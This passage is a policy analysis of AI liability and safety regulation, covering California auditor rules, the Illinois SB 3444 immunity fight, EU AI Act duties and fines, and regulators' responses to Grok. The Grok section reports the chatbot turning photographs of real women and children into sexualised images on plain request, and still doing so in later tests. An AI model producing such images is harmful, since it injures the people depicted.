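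A companion law, AB 1405, deals with the auditors' independence. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California must set up a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029, and from then on unregistered auditors may not carry out audits covered by the law. Registered auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier version would also have barred them from working for the company for 12 months afterwards. Without that ban, an auditor could join a developer's staff right after giving it a favourable report, unless the law's general rule on conflicts of interest prevented it.

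Illinois will require audits from January 2028, a year before California must have its registry of auditors in place, and few firms have the skills to do the work. At first, officials who want to rely on these audits will have to judge the auditors for themselves.

### The fight over immunity in Illinois

Illinois bill SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have gone much further than any of these laws. As introduced, it would have freed a developer from liability for "critical harms" that the developer did not cause intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model and publish a transparency report.

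Victims of an AI-assisted attack would most naturally sue for negligence, arguing that the developer had been careless. The bill would have ruled out that claim and left them to prove recklessness, which usually means the developer knew of a serious risk and disregarded it. In exchange, the public would have received a high-level summary of the developer's tests and precautions, with redactions. The immunity would have rewarded disclosure more than safety, because the bill set no minimum for how well the safeguards had to work. A developer that accurately reported mediocre results would have had the same protection as one with the best classifiers in the industry.

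The definition of critical harm covered incidents in which at least 100 people died or were seriously injured, or property damage reached $1 billion. Ordinary liability still applied below those limits, so, oddly, a developer might have had to compensate the victims of a chemical attack that injured 90 people but not those of one that injured 110. The definition also left out cyberattacks that a person directed with a model's help, so the shield would not have covered the kind of misuse at issue in June.

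A developer that had already written a similar protocol could also have met the conditions by agreeing to follow the EU's code for general-purpose AI, or by letting a US federal agency test its models and publish information about the results. The agency did not have to find the models safe. OpenAI had made a related proposal in August 2025, when Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked Newsom to let developers satisfy California's requirements through federal and international schemes. That request concerned duplicate regulation, but SB 3444 would have extended the idea to victims' claims.

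Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI backed the bill in April 2026 and Anthropic opposed it. Cesar Fernandez of Anthropic said that transparency laws should not provide a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project thought the bill had little chance. He told WIRED that 90 per cent of people his group polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). The figure comes from an opponent of the bill, and people are likely to object when asked about exempting companies from liability.

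By May OpenAI had changed its position. Miller's *It's just a bill* (2026) reprints a report that OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate that the company did not support the liability safe harbour. She said OpenAI had testified for SB 3444 because the bill might help to align state and national standards, and that its silence on liability had been misread as an endorsement. OpenAI and Anthropic both then supported SB 315, which contains no such safe harbour. As of early April, the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) listed a committee referral on 18 February as the last action on that bill.

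A better argument for limiting liability than the one SB 3444 rested on is that fear of lawsuits may discourage developers from documenting jailbreaks, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out. A legislature could address this by protecting the reports while leaving developers liable for the harm. US evidence law already has a similar rule for repairs. Courts generally do not let an injured person use a company's later safety improvements to prove negligence, because doing so would discourage such improvements. On the same principle, a new classifier should not count as an admission that the old one was defective.

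### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those that pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations does. Article 55 requires developers of these models to test them, including adversarially, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and tampering.

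In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice that explains how developers can meet these duties. Signatories to its safety and security chapter promise safeguards that are sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, including jailbreaks, given how they release the model. They must define an acceptable level of risk in advance, with a margin for error, and release the model only if it stays within that level. They also send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators.

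The Code therefore makes good safeguards a condition for release, although the developer first judges whether it has met the condition. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Signing the Code gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act, but under the Code's own terms adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A developer would get a formal presumption of compliance only by following a harmonised standard (a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request), and only for the duties that the standard covers. Developers that reject the Code must show by other means that they comply, and the Commission has told them to expect more requests for information.

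Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers who break these rules up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 101 requires it to take a developer's commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount, so they may reduce the fine. This credit is worth more than it would be in Illinois because the maximum fine is much higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while the Illinois limit for a first violation is $1 million whatever the company's size.

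The Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it considers it necessary and appropriate, it can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. It can do so even if the model has a clean test record and the developer adheres to the Code.

European law instead gives developers a procedure. Before requesting a measure, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to strengthen its safeguards, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds to act. Anthropic's settlement with the Commerce Department in June followed a similar course, but the European procedure existed before any dispute began, and developers normally have a right to be heard except in urgent cases.

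An official in Brussels who received Amazon's report could still have acted quickly. The Act does not define how large a risk must be before a recall is appropriate. Much will depend on how the Commission uses a power it has held only since August.

### Grok's image tools

Regulators' treatment of xAI in early 2026 shows how they respond when safeguards are clearly weak and the harm has already happened. From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked xAI's chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real women, and sometimes children, into sexualised images. Grok often complied with plain requests, so users seldom needed a jailbreak.

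X first limited the tool to paying subscribers. On 14 January 2026 it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Regulators responded to the change in different ways.

| Authority | Action before the change | Action after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Blocked Grok | Restored access on 1 February, with conditions |
| Malaysia | Blocked Grok | Restored access on 23 January |
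| Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator | Opened an investigation on 12 January | Welcomed the change and continued the investigation |
| California's attorney general | Opened an investigation on 14 January | Sent a cease-and-desist letter on 16 January |
| European Commission | Ordered X to keep its documents about Grok | Opened formal proceedings on 26 January |

Better safeguards helped X most with the two governments that had cut off access. A block is meant to prevent further harm, so a credible fix removes much of the reason for it. Ofcom and the Commission, however, were asking whether X had assessed and reduced the risks before it offered the tool, and nothing X did in mid-January could change that. The fix could still reduce any fine from Ofcom, because its penalty guidelines treat prompt steps to end a breach as a reason for a lower one.

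The fix was also less complete than X's announcement suggested. In February, Reuters reporters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people in many of their tests, even when told that the person had not agreed. Some governments restored access based on company assurances that nobody independent had checked.

Grok stayed online in Britain and the EU while regulators investigated, despite thousands of images of real victims. Fable 5 went offline worldwide within a day or so of officials hearing about a jailbreak that had no known victims. Fable 5's safeguards were stronger by any measure, so safeguard quality cannot explain the difference. It arose partly because officials feared a much larger harm from Fable 5, and partly because the authorities had different legal powers. Ofcom had to follow a statute that sets out how an investigation proceeds and generally requires a court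 order to block a service, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick could impose a licence requirement by letter.

xAI's signature on the EU Code did not help it either. The Code requires every signatory to assess the risks from weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. It does not list sexualised images of private individuals, and the Commission brought its case under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. Even if xAI had the best biological classifiers in the industry, regulators could not have used them to judge whether Grok would produce such images.
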